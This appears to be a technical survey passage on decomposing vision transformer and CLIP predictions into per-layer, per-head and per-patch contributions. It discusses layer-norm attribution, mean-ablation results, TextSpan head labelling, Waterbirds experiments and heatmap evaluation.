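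As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose LaSt-ViT, which builds the image vector from the final patch tokens. It first smooths each patch's vector along its entries. For each entry, it then ranks the patches by how large the smoothed value is relative to the change made by smoothing, and averages the original values of the top $K$ patches. The patches that contribute to the most entries lie mainly on the object. LaSt-ViT raises the label-trained network's box score from 42.7 to 55.1 per cent.

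In a CLIP-type model with 196 patches, averaging the top 98 gave 56.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 55.8 for attention pooling. The score for outlining objects from patch tokens rose from 10.7 to 75.9. Averaging all 196 patches raised that score to only 13.5, so the gain comes from the selection. A network can evidently be just as accurate when its image vector draws mainly on object patches, but these results don't show which patches contribute to an ordinary class token.

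### Interpreting a term from the background

In a late layer, the weighted value term of a patch of sky may carry information about a bird elsewhere in the image, so a large term at that position is not evidence that the sky influenced the prediction. The sky may still matter, since backgrounds contain some class information.

On a map of weighted value terms, sinks with short value vectors almost disappear, but sinks with a longer, constant value vector are more of a problem. Suppose a sink's OV-transformed vector is (2, 0) in every image and its weight is 0.5. It adds 1 to the dog-over-cat margin even when the picture shows a cat. If the sink sits on a patch of sky, the sky appears on the map as strong evidence for a dog.

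Subtracting each position's average term over many images removes this constant only if the sink always has the same position. A high-norm patch may fall on square 12 in one image and on square 180 in the next, so the average for each square contains only a small part of the constant, and most of the constant stays on the map. A register, whether trained or added afterwards, gives the constant a fixed position, so subtracting the average removes it.

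A register's term doesn't correspond to any part of the image, so a map of the last layer's patch terms leaves it out. This omission doesn't matter if the term is the same for every image, but any image-specific content in it came from patches in earlier layers. Assigning that content to parts of the image requires a method that undoes the mixing in those layers.

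## Writing the prediction as a sum over layers, heads and patches

Earlier layers mix tokens, so it is hard to tell which part of the image a weighted value term came from. The score for a class can still be written as a sum, with one number for each MLP and one for each token in each head. Gandelsman and colleagues used this sum to study CLIP, and the same algebra applies to an ordinary classifier.

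### The full identity

The final class token is its starting vector plus the output $a^l$ of every attention layer and the output $m^l$ of every MLP. Each $a^l$ is itself a sum of weighted value terms

$$t_i^{l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{OV}^{l,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(z_i^{l-1})$$

and a constant vector $e^l$, which collects the layer's biases. Substituting gives

$$z_0^L = z_0^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} t_i^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} e^l$$

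For ViT-B/16, the sum has 28,368 weighted value terms, 12 MLP terms, and 13 vectors that are the same for every image. The layer normalisations inside the network do not complicate the sum, because each term uses the normalised token that the head received.

The final normalisation needs more care, since it acts on the whole sum. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $z_0^L$, we can write it as

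$$\mathrm{LN}(z_0^L) = A \odot z_0^L - B, \qquad A = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad B = \mu A - \beta$$

The factor $A$ multiplies each term separately, so with $\tilde w_k = A \odot w_k$ the score for class $k$ becomes

$$s_k = \langle \tilde w_k, z_0^0\rangle + \sum_{l,h,i} \langle \tilde w_k, t_i^{l,h}\rangle + \sum_{l} \langle \tilde w_k, m^l\rangle + \sum_{l} \langle \tilde w_k, e^l\rangle - \langle w_k, B\rangle + b_k$$

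Adding these numbers up by head or by token gives each head's or each token's share of the score.

In CLIP, the class vector is computed from a text as $w_k = P^{\top} M_{\text{text}}(t_k)$, and there is no $b_k$. The sum then equals the dot product of the image vector and the text vector. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity.

### Dividing up the constant

The equation is exact for the image that produced it, but it doesn't assign the vector $B$ to any particular term. Gandelsman and colleagues absorb $A$ into the projection matrix $P$ and split $B$ equally among all the weighted value terms. The equal split is a convention, and other ways of dividing $B$ would give the same total.

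The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one could instead subtract each term's own mean from it, leaving only $\beta$ over. Suppose the class token is the sum of $p = (3,0,0)$ and $q = (3,3,3)$, which is (6, 3, 3) with mean 4. Normalisation first subtracts the mean, leaving (2, −1, −1). An equal split subtracts 2 from every entry of both terms, so $p$ becomes (1, −2, −2) and $q$ becomes (1, 1, 1). Subtracting each term's own mean turns $p$ into (2, −1, −1) and $q$ into (0, 0, 0). So $q$ supplies half of the first entry under the equal split, but none of it under the second method. The second method seems the better choice here, since normalisation would give the same direction with or without $q$.

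The equal split has the advantage of changing every weighted value term by the same amount, so differences between two patches or between two heads don't depend on it. It does affect comparisons between attention and MLPs, because the MLP terms receive no part of $B$.

### What it costs to freeze the scale

The other choice is to use the standard deviation $\sigma$ from the actual run, which researchers call freezing the scale. But removing a term would change $\sigma$, and normalisation would then rescale all the remaining terms.

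Suppose the two terms are $a = (2,0,-2)$ and $b = (1,-2,1)$, which add up to $(3,-2,-1)$. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.16, so without gain and bias the first coordinate after normalisation is 3/2.16 = 1.39. With the standard deviation frozen at 2.16, $a$ contributes 0.93 of this and $b$ contributes 0.46. If we remove $b$ and recompute the standard deviation, it falls to 1.63 and the first coordinate becomes 2/1.63 = 1.22. Removing $b$ lowers the coordinate by only 0.16, about a third of $b$'s contribution under the frozen scale.

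| First coordinate | Share with frozen scale | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Term $a$ | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Term $b$ | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Sum | 1.39 | 0.85 |

The shares add up to the coordinate, unlike the drops from removing each term. A share can also understate the drop. In the third coordinate, $b$'s share is 0.46, but removing $b$ lowers the value by 0.76, from −0.46 to −1.22. The share and the drop can even have opposite signs. If $b$ were (1, −4, 3), its share of the first coordinate would be +0.34, but removing it would raise that coordinate from 1.02 to 1.22.

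Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the discrepancy in GPT-2 Small, a language model. For every attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, normalised the result again, and compared the change in the correct next word's score with the head's frozen-scale share. On average, the two differed by 49 per cent of the size of the actual change. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing the standard deviation with a fixed number, one normalisation layer at a time. The difference in the resulting model was zero, as it must be when the scale is fixed. Four sizes of GPT-2 modified this way predicted text only slightly worse than before.

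The 49 per cent figure may not apply to image classifiers. Baroni and colleagues also looked at the score of one word by itself, so their measure includes changes that raise or lower all scores together without affecting the prediction.

Part of the discrepancy tends to go in one direction, because removing a head usually shortens the final vector and normalisation then enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a removed head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. It also finds cases like the one with the wrong sign, where zeroing a head with a positive direct effect strengthens the model's preference for the right word.

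Whether this makes frozen shares wrong depends on the question. Baroni and colleagues want to know what would happen without the head, so for them the frozen share is an approximation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) takes the opposite view and freezes the scale on purpose. It argues that a gradient passed through the normalisation includes compensation by other components, and so underestimates the component under study. If the goal is to divide up a score the network has already computed, freezing is the only one of the two options whose shares add up to that score.

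Freezing the scale is less of a problem when we only ask which of two classes scores higher. Suppose removing a term changes the scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$. If we ignore the constants ($\epsilon$, $\beta$ and the $b_k$), the actual margin between the classes is the frozen margin multiplied by $\sigma/\sigma'$, which is positive, so the same class scores higher either way. This is consistent with a result from language models in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), where direct projections of neurons and of whole layers differ from measured direct effects only in magnitude.

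Some components act almost entirely through the normalisation scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons whose outputs hardly point towards any word but lengthen the residual stream, so that normalisation shrinks all the word scores and the model becomes less confident. For some of these neurons, the direct effect measured with the denominator fixed is a small fraction of the total effect, while for randomly chosen neurons the two do not differ significantly. A similar component in an image classifier would get a share near zero for every class, even though it changed the probabilities. In CLIP, such rescaling would largely cancel because the cosine divides by the length of the image vector.

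### Which layers supply the differences between images

Most of the roughly 28,000 terms hardly matter for classification. Gandelsman and colleagues showed this by mean-ablation on three OpenCLIP models. They ran a model on an image, replaced some of the terms in the sum with their averages over the ImageNet validation set, and classified the image from the new total. Because the layers had already run, replacing one term could not change another, so the test measures only direct effects. Replacing a term that is the same for every image has no effect, however large the vector is, because the term equals its average.

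The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The class token's own terms are those that it writes into itself through attention.

| Model | Nothing replaced | All MLP terms | Class token's own terms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

In ViT-L/14, the direct contributions of all the MLPs together add about one percentage point of accuracy, and the class token's own terms add slightly less. In ViT-B/16, replacing both groups of terms reduced accuracy less than replacing the MLP terms alone, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence of which terms matter more.

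The remaining part of the sum is what the patches contribute through attention, and most of it comes from the late layers. Averaging every attention layer except the last four made no significant difference to accuracy, while averaging those four as well reduced it drastically. In another experiment, on ViT-L/14, Gandelsman and colleagues averaged all the MLPs and the first 20 attention layers, leaving only the last four, and confined the contribution of each remaining head to 60 directions. Accuracy was still 72.77 per cent.

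Accuracy, though, changes only when the predicted class changes for some images, and even then newly correct images can offset newly wrong ones. The terms that Gandelsman and colleagues replaced with their averages could therefore still matter for a particular image.

The concentration in the last layers also doesn't hold for all vision transformers. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) wrote a program that follows a network's computation backwards from the output and splits every linear step into its terms. The program also works for networks without a class token. They applied it to six networks and replaced the layers' direct contributions with their averages, one layer after another, starting with the last. Accuracy soon fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2. In DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, it declined gradually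 and reached zero only after they had replaced the contributions of more than half of the layers. Replacing those of the last four layers hardly reduced MaxViT's accuracy.

Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that the four networks with a gradual decline all trained on ImageNet, and suggest that such networks store the features useful for ImageNet redundantly in many layers. Labels can't explain the gradual decline, because DINO learned without them. But the six networks differ in architecture and training method as well as in data, so the redundancy explanation remains a plausible guess. It would also reconcile the gradual decline with Ghiasi and colleagues' result that a class token can collect nearly all the information it needs in the last layer. If several layers supply the same information, the last layer may be enough on its own even if the network doesn't depend on it.

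### Why MLPs matter despite their small direct effect

An MLP updates every token, but only its output for the class token, $m^l$, has its own term in the sum. Its updates to the 196 patch tokens appear only inside the vectors $z_i^l$ that later heads read. The table therefore doesn't show that CLIP hardly needs its MLPs.

Suppose an MLP detects fur in patch B and adds a vector to that patch's token. A later head gives the patch an attention weight of 0.2, and its OV matrix turns the added vector into (3, 1). If we ignore normalisation, the class token receives 0.2 × (3, 1) = (0.6, 0.2). The sum attributes this contribution to the head and patch B but not to the MLP, even though the contribution would not exist without the MLP.

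To describe such cases, we can compare two runs of the network. In the second run, we replace a component's output, for instance by its average, and let all later layers respond. The change in the score is the component's total effect, which has two parts:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{indirect effect}$$

The direct effect is the change we would see if every later layer repeated its original output. The indirect effect is the additional change that comes from later layers receiving different inputs. The MLP that detects fur has a direct effect of zero and a large indirect effect.

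The direct and indirect effects can also cancel. Suppose layer 1 adds 2 to a score and layer 2 adds 1, but layer 2 adds 3 when layer 1's output is removed. Removing layer 1 then has a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of +2, so the total effect is zero and the score stays at 3. The decomposition still correctly attributes two thirds of the original score to layer 1, because it describes only the original run, while the total effect compares that run with one in which layer 1 is removed.

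Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured one of the indirect routes. They describe the direct effects of CLIP's MLPs as close to constant, and instead followed each neuron's output through the value vectors of all later attention heads to the final class token. They call the contribution that arrives this way the neuron's second-order effect. When they replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6 per cent. A single MLP layer can thus strongly influence the prediction through later attention heads.

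When Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of the same neurons inside the network and let the later layers respond, accuracy fell only to 52.3 per cent, even though this intervention cuts every route and not just one. They explain the smaller drop by self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. Later components can't do this in the second-order test, because it subtracts the contributions after the network has run. That test also leaves out the neurons' influence on later attention weights and later MLPs, so neither number fully measures the layer's importance.

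The second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10 of the 12, next to the attention layers with the largest direct effects. This suggests that in CLIP the MLPs prepare the tokens and the last few attention layers transfer the result to the class token.

### A study that finds contributions from many layers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* that CLIP's final class token draws on layers throughout the network, which seems to contradict the finding that the last layers dominate.

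Their tool, the cross-layer transcoder, is a trained substitute for a network's MLPs. In each layer, an encoder converts the input of a token's MLP into a long list of features, most of which are zero. A set of learned matrices then predicts the MLP's output in layer $j$ from that token's features in layers 1 to $j$:

$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} c_{i\to j}$$

Here $c_{i\to j}$ is the part of the prediction that comes from the features of layer $i$. Its score is its projection onto the whole prediction, $\langle c_{i\to j}, \hat y_j\rangle / \lVert \hat y_j\rVert^2$, averaged over images. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights use the same formula, with tokens in place of layers.

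The substitutes work well for the class token. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the class token's MLPs with them in all 12 layers of a ViT-B/32. Accuracy on ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, was between 80.3 and 80.9 per cent, depending on the type of encoder, compared with 80.4 per cent for the original network. When they replaced the patch tokens' MLPs instead, accuracy fell to between 60.3 and 72.0 per cent. Errors in what the MLPs do to patch tokens evidently matter more, which fits the account that MLPs act mainly through patch tokens. The comparison is not quite even, because this network has 49 patch tokens and errors can spread between them.

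Based on the scores, each MLP's output for patch tokens comes mostly from features of the same layer. For the class token, the contributions are spread over many layers, and some early layers score at least as high as the last. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the final class token gathers information over the whole depth of the network.

However, they divide up a reconstruction of the last MLP's output, which corresponds to a single term, $m^L$, in the full sum, rather than the final class token. It includes no attention outputs, which carry nearly all the direct effect in OpenCLIP, and the researchers name adding attention heads as future work. A layer's share in the full sum is what the layer wrote, but here it is how much the features found at that depth help to predict a later output. Those features come from a residual stream that already contains everything earlier layers wrote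 and passes most of it on, so the same information may be available at several depths. Which depth it is attributed to then depends on training.

Finally, the score counts output that is the same for every image, which mean-ablation ignores. Suppose that the last MLP writes (10, 1) for half of the images and (10, −1) for the other half. If features from an early layer supply (10, 0) and features from the last layer supply the rest, the early layer scores 0.99 and the last layer 0.01, even though only the last layer's part differs between images. Something like this is likely in CLIP, where the MLPs' direct effects are nearly constant and the class token of a ViT-L/14 holds less class information than an average patch until the final layers. Scores computed with the average removed would show whether it happens, but Chatzoudis and colleagues don't report them.

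They checked the scores by removing parts of the reconstruction in a ViT-B/32. For each image, they either left out the highest-scoring source layer or kept only the four highest-scoring ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent when they changed only the class token.

| Dataset | Whole reconstruction | Top layer left out | Only top four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31 | 59.91 | 60.72 |
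| COCO | 43.26 | 42.78 | 43.00 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.54 | 74.86 | 80.48 |

The loss of almost six points on ImageNet-100 shows that the top-scoring layer's part is important to the reconstruction. Because Chatzoudis and colleagues set the missing parts to zero instead of to their averages, the loss doesn't show that this part carries information about the image. In the example, leaving out (10, 0) could change many predictions, even though it would shift the class token by the same vector for every image.

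The two findings are therefore compatible. In the OpenCLIP models, the differences between images that determine the class enter the class token directly through the last four attention layers. The output of the last MLP is a small part of the same total, but it can still be predictable from features at many depths.

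## What the terms show about single heads and single patches

CLIP's ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and cuts an image into 256 patches, so the sum for one image contains almost 99,000 weighted value terms. Gandelsman and colleagues make them readable by adding them up in two ways. Let $c_i^{l,h}$ be the weighted value term of token $i$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, after the final normalisation and the projection into the space that CLIP's images and texts share. Then

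$$c^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_i^{l,h}, \qquad c_i = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_i^{l,h}$$

The vector $c^{l,h}$ is the sum of what one head adds to the class token from all positions, and $c_i$ is the sum of what all the heads add from position $i$. Both are in the same space as the text vectors, so the dot product of either with a text vector $\tau$ gives its contribution to the match between the image and that text. Terms in either sum can cancel each other, and the total does not show this.

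### Labelling a head with texts

A dot product shows how well a head's vector matches a text that someone has already thought of. To find suitable texts automatically, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan, which looks for texts along which the head's vector varies most between images:

1. Run the network on many images and record the head's vector for each.
2. Encode a large pool of candidate texts, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space spanned by the head's vectors.
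3. Take the dot product of every text with every head vector, and choose the text whose dot products have the greatest variance.
4. Subtract from every head vector and every text vector its projection on the chosen text.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough texts.

Suppose a head writes (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1) for four images, and the pool has three texts.

| Text | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after removing "red" | Variance, round 2 |
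|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | 9 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "crimson" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "stripes" | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

TextSpan chooses "red" first and "stripes" second. Without step 4, it would have chosen "crimson" second, which mostly repeats "red". TextSpan's choices depend on variance, so a vector that the head writes for every image doesn't affect them.

The aim is to find the set of texts that together explain the most variance, and choosing one text at a time only approximates this. In round 2, what is left of "crimson" points in the same direction as "stripes", so both would explain the same variance, but "stripes" is chosen because its vector is longer. That seems reasonable, since the remainder of "crimson" has little to do with crimson. However, a label chosen in a late round describes what remains of a text after several subtractions, which may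 differ from the text's meaning.

The main pool was 3,498 sentences that ChatGPT wrote as general descriptions of images. When Gandelsman and colleagues saw patterns in the first results, they asked ChatGPT for more sentences of the same kind, such as more colours and letters. A head can therefore get a long, tidy list only if the pool has many sentences about the property it responds to, as it does for colour.

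Using only 60 TextSpan directions per head, the last four attention layers of ViT-L/14 alone reached 72.77 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.25 for the full model. This is weak evidence that the texts fit the heads, because each head writes into a subspace of at most 64 dimensions (tokens of length 1024 divided among 16 heads), and 60 independent directions cover nearly all of it whatever texts they come from. The comparison between pools is better evidence, since the sentences preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors did for every number of directions tested, from 10 to 60.

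### Heads with and without a clear role

For some heads, the texts at the top of the list have an obvious theme. The table counts layers from 1 to 24.

| Head | Examples from its top five texts |
|---|---|
| Colour (layer 23) | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Counting (layer 24) | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
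| Place (layer 22) | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| No clear role (layer 21) | "Image snapped in Spain", "An image of a Preschool Teacher", "A breeze" |

These role names are interpretations. Four of the colour head's five texts describe pictures with little colour, so the head may respond to how colourful an image is more than to any particular hue. Two other heads in the last four layers have lists of hues such as yellow, orange and pink, which suggests that several heads respond to colour. The counting head's list mixes numbers of people with written numbers, and either could drive the head. Another head's top texts all name letters, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that later work also found letter-reading heads in late layers.

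Gandelsman and colleagues checked the roles of some heads by searching for the images whose vectors from one head were most similar to those of a given picture. For one picture, the search with the colour head returned other images of black-and-white objects. For a picture of two objects, the search with the counting head returned more pictures of two objects. These results support the roles assigned to the heads, but they are only selected examples.

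Many heads have lists like the last one in the table. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three explanations: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right texts, or the head may have a role only in combination with other heads. Even when a list is coherent, its top five texts may cover only a small part of the variance in the head's output.

Later work on language models has quantified a head's role and tested it by intervening. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) restrict the pool to words for one topic and measure how much of a head's variance those words explain. They used country names to choose heads in Mistral-7B, then reversed the sign of those heads' output. Reversing eight heads, 0.8 per cent of the total, made the model noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions declined more gradually. Reversing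 random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. This intervention measures the heads' total effect, which a test on the final sum does not.

### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues used the head roles on Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures in which a waterbird or a landbird is pasted onto a background of water or land. Models often misclassify birds whose background doesn't match their type, and the usual score is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst.

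If some heads specialise in places, removing their terms should make the background matter less. Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, marked every head whose list seemed to describe a geographical location or type of place, and replaced the direct contributions of these heads with their averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

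| Model | Nothing removed (%) | Location heads (%) | Random heads, best of five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

In ViT-L/14, accuracy in the worst group rises by 25.2 points. It rose by 10 points in the best random trial, so about 15 points of the gain depend on choosing the location heads. The gain in ViT-H/14 is much smaller, but the accuracies of the individual groups suggest an explanation other than failure.

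| Bird and background | ViT-L/14 before and after (%) | ViT-H/14 before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbird on water | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

The background's influence can be measured by the gap in accuracy between the same kind of bird on water and on land. Removing location heads roughly halves this gap in both models. In ViT-L/14, it shrinks from 26.9 to 14.3 points for waterbirds and from 47.1 to 22.0 for landbirds. In ViT-H/14, it shrinks from 32.6 to 19.0 for waterbirds and from 25.4 to 10.1 for landbirds. ViT-H/14 still does badly in its worst group because it mistakes many waterbirds for landbirds on either background, and the ablation doesn't correct that.

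The experiment is stronger evidence for the heads' roles than the lists are, because it tests a prediction based on them. The experiment covers only what the location heads write directly into the class token. Background information can still reach the model's output through other heads, which may be why a gap remains.

### From heads to patches

The second sum, $c_i$, gives one vector per position. Its dot product with a text vector, calculated for every patch, forms a heatmap of how much each position contributed to the match with that text. Gandelsman and colleagues then subtract the average heatmap for all the ImageNet classes. If $\bar\tau$ is the average of the class text vectors, this is the same as changing the text:

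$$\langle c_i, \tau\rangle - \langle c_i, \bar\tau\rangle = \langle c_i,\, \tau - \bar\tau\rangle$$

The map therefore shows how much each position favours the chosen class over the average class. A position that matches every class sentence equally well, perhaps because they all contain "An image of a", gets a value of zero. An attention sink whose constant vector favours the chosen class stays on the map, because the subtracted average is taken over texts, not images.

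The same calculation, without the sum over heads, gives a map for a single head and text. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, one place head in layer 23 wrote most strongly in the direction of "Photo taken in Paris, France", and this contribution came from the patches on the tower.

Gandelsman and colleagues scored the maps for all heads together on ImageNet-segmentation, a set of 4,276 images with outlined objects. For each image, they made a heatmap for the correct class, counted every position above a threshold as part of the object, and compared the result with the outline.

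| Method | Pixels correct (%) | Mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 65.67 | 43.83 |
| GradCAM, which uses gradients | 70.27 | 44.50 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) | 69.21 | 47.47 |
| Sum of weighted value terms | 75.21 | 54.50 |

The weighted value terms score 7 points higher in mean intersection over union (mIoU) than the method of Chefer and colleagues, which passes relevance scores backwards through the attention layers, and almost 11 points higher than raw attention. This fits the earlier evidence that attention weights alone are a poor measure of contribution.

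### Why a good outline is not proof

A heatmap is faithful if it marks what the model's answer depended on. The segmentation test instead measures how closely the map matches an outline that a person drew around the object. When a model uses the background, a faithful map scores worse for marking it. For example, if CLIP classifies a landbird as a waterbird because of the water behind it, a faithful map for "waterbird" has to mark the water. A program that outlined the main object without using CLIP at all would score very well.

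The test also uses the text of the correct class even when the model predicted another class, so some of the maps do not explain the model's prediction. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) describes localisation tests as a rationalisation of CLIP's prediction rather than a measure of faithfulness. It adds that their results need not agree with those of insertion and deletion tests, which measure how the model's performance changes as one reveals or hides the pixels that a map ranks highest.

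A map of weighted value terms is faithful in one limited sense without any test, because its values are by definition what each position contributed in the direction of the text embedding. The segmentation score shows that in CLIP, the positions that contribute most in favour of a class tend to lie on the object, which the algebra doesn't guarantee. At least for CLIP, this counts against Shi and colleagues' idea that the class token represents an object mainly through background patches. They based that idea on the similarity of final states, not on contributions. However, the segmentation score concerns positions in late layers, after attention has mixed the patches.

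### Weighted terms compared with patch states

In *TraceCLIP*, from July 2026, Liu and colleagues compared the weighted value terms with two other vectors for each patch. They used each kind of vector to name the objects in labelled boxes, and also tested whether it could locate an object. For each object in the COCO photographs, they found the patch whose vector best matched the category's name and checked whether that patch lay in the object's box.

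| Vector used for each patch | ViT-B/16 (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final patch state | 19.9 | 14.0 |
| Values from the last layer | 21.8 | 26.4 |
| Weighted value terms from the last layer | 65.7 | 68.9 |

Final patch states are a weak baseline because, on average, they match the category name slightly better outside the box than inside it. *The Explainability Illusion* finds the same inversion throughout the CLIP family. In OpenAI's ViT-B/16, object patches scored higher on average than background patches in only 2.0 per cent of images, compared with 98.4 per cent in an ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier.

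Liu and colleagues also found that in the last block of ViT-B/16, the vector that attention adds to each patch pointed to the object in 48.9 per cent of cases. After the residual connection added this vector to the patch's previous state, the figure fell to 19.2 per cent. Replacing the MLP's output with its average over positions didn't restore the figure. The last attention layer thus adds useful information to the patches too, but each patch's previous state obscures it.

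The comparison with last-layer values is more interesting, because attention weights are supposed to be the only difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the class token's weights select the evidence that best matches language. When the score is a cosine, which ignores length, the weights can do this in only one way. In a network with a single head, weighting the values would have no effect on which patch scores highest. With several heads, the vector for patch $i$ is

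$$C_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_i^h\, u_i^h$$

and the weights change its direction by changing how much each head counts. For example, suppose the text vector is (1, 0), and a patch has the OV-transformed vectors (2, 0) in one head and (0, 4) in another. Their unweighted sum is (2, 4), which has a cosine of 0.45 with the text. Weights of 0.3 and 0.01 turn the sum into (0.6, 0.04), and the cosine rises to nearly 1. Halving both weights would leave the cosine the same. If the pointing test uses cosines, as the test with labelled boxes does, the improvement can't come from the class token attending more to the object overall. It has to come from the mixture of heads at each patch.

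It is also doubtful that the comparison isolates the effect of the weights. The formula for the weighted terms leaves out the value bias and the final normalisation, and the description of the values doesn't specify how either was handled. Either can change a cosine, and a constant bias added to every patch's vector can hide the differences between patches.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues adds to the doubt. They used the same two kinds of vector from ViT-B/16 to assign a category to every part of an image, on five segmentation datasets. The unweighted values reached an average mIoU of 26.3 and the weighted terms 25.6, so the weighted terms' large advantage disappeared. Segmentation involves choosing the best category for each patch, while the pointing test involves choosing the best patch for a category. A patch that matches all texts unusually well can therefore spoil the pointing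 test without affecting segmentation. But this doesn't explain why the values did far worse than the weighted terms at naming the object in a box, which also involves choosing between categories. Differences in how the two experiments processed the values could explain the conflict. Setting every attention weight in the formula for $C_i$ to the same number, and changing nothing else, would show what the weights contribute.

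The full TraceCLIP method uses the weighted terms to assign each patch a provisional category, then limits the mixing of values between patches of different categories. This limit raises the average mIoU from 37.5 to 39.8.

### Image encoders without a matching text encoder

DeiT, DINO and Swin have no text encoder, so their heads' vectors can't be compared with sentences directly. Balasubramanian and colleagues translate them into CLIP's space. They train a separate linear map $f_j$ for each component $j$ of the network, such as a head or an MLP, so that the translated contributions add up to approximately CLIP's vector for the same image:

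$$\text{loss} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_j f_j(c_j),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_j \lVert f_j^{\top} f_j - I\rVert$$

Here $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's image vector, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the first term is averaged over images. The second term keeps each map close to a rotation or reflection, which leaves lengths and angles unchanged. Without it, a map could stretch a minor part of a head's output until it looked like the head's main role. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the maps preserve the order of lengths, both within and between components, only if they are all rotations or reflections scaled by the same factor.

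The translation is only approximate. DeiT has its own class vectors, so Balasubramanian and colleagues could run TextSpan with both those and the translated vectors. On average, 18.5 per cent of the ten class names chosen for a component were the same in both runs, compared with 8 per cent when they used one map for all components. Many of the other names were closely related, but a translated label is weaker evidence about a head than a label in CLIP itself.

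They also found that roles are rarely confined to one component. Many components in the networks trained on ImageNet encode the same property, and single components in Swin and MaxViT don't respond strongly to any property. They therefore score every component for every property instead of naming roles. To score a component for "pattern", they take the directions for words such as "spotted" and "striped", and correlate the component's output along these directions with the whole image vector's across many images. Correlation ignores size, so making a component's output a thousand times smaller wouldn't change its score. The score shows where a property can be read, but not how much each component contributes to it.

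Balasubramanian and colleagues took ten components that scored high for location and low for birds, and replaced them with their averages. Accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group rose from 73.3 to 81.5 per cent in DeiT, from 80.0 to 91.1 in DINO and from 83.4 to 87.1 in Swin. They made their own version of the dataset and report no random control. In CLIP, the worst group improved from 50.7 to 74.4 per cent, but accuracy fell from 92.0 to 81.4 for waterbirds on water and from 94.8 to 85.7 for landbirds on land, because the location components had been helping where the background matches the bird. Heatmaps from the translated terms outlined objects better than the method of Chefer and colleagues, with an mIoU of 52.9 against 47.9 in DeiT and 48.6 against 45.4 in DINO.

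### Splitting the pooling layer of CLIP's ResNets

Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet as image encoder, with a single attention layer at the end. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split this layer more finely than by head. The last convolutional layer produces a vector for every location in the image, and each entry of the vector is the activation of one neuron. The average of these vectors serves as the class token, which attends to all the locations once. What neuron $n$ contributes through head $h$ is then

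$$r^{n,h} = \Big(\sum_{i=0}^{K} \alpha_i^h\, z_{i,n}\Big)\, W_n^h$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's entry in token $i$, $K$ is the number of locations, and $W_n^h$ is the row of the head's OV matrix that belongs to the neuron.

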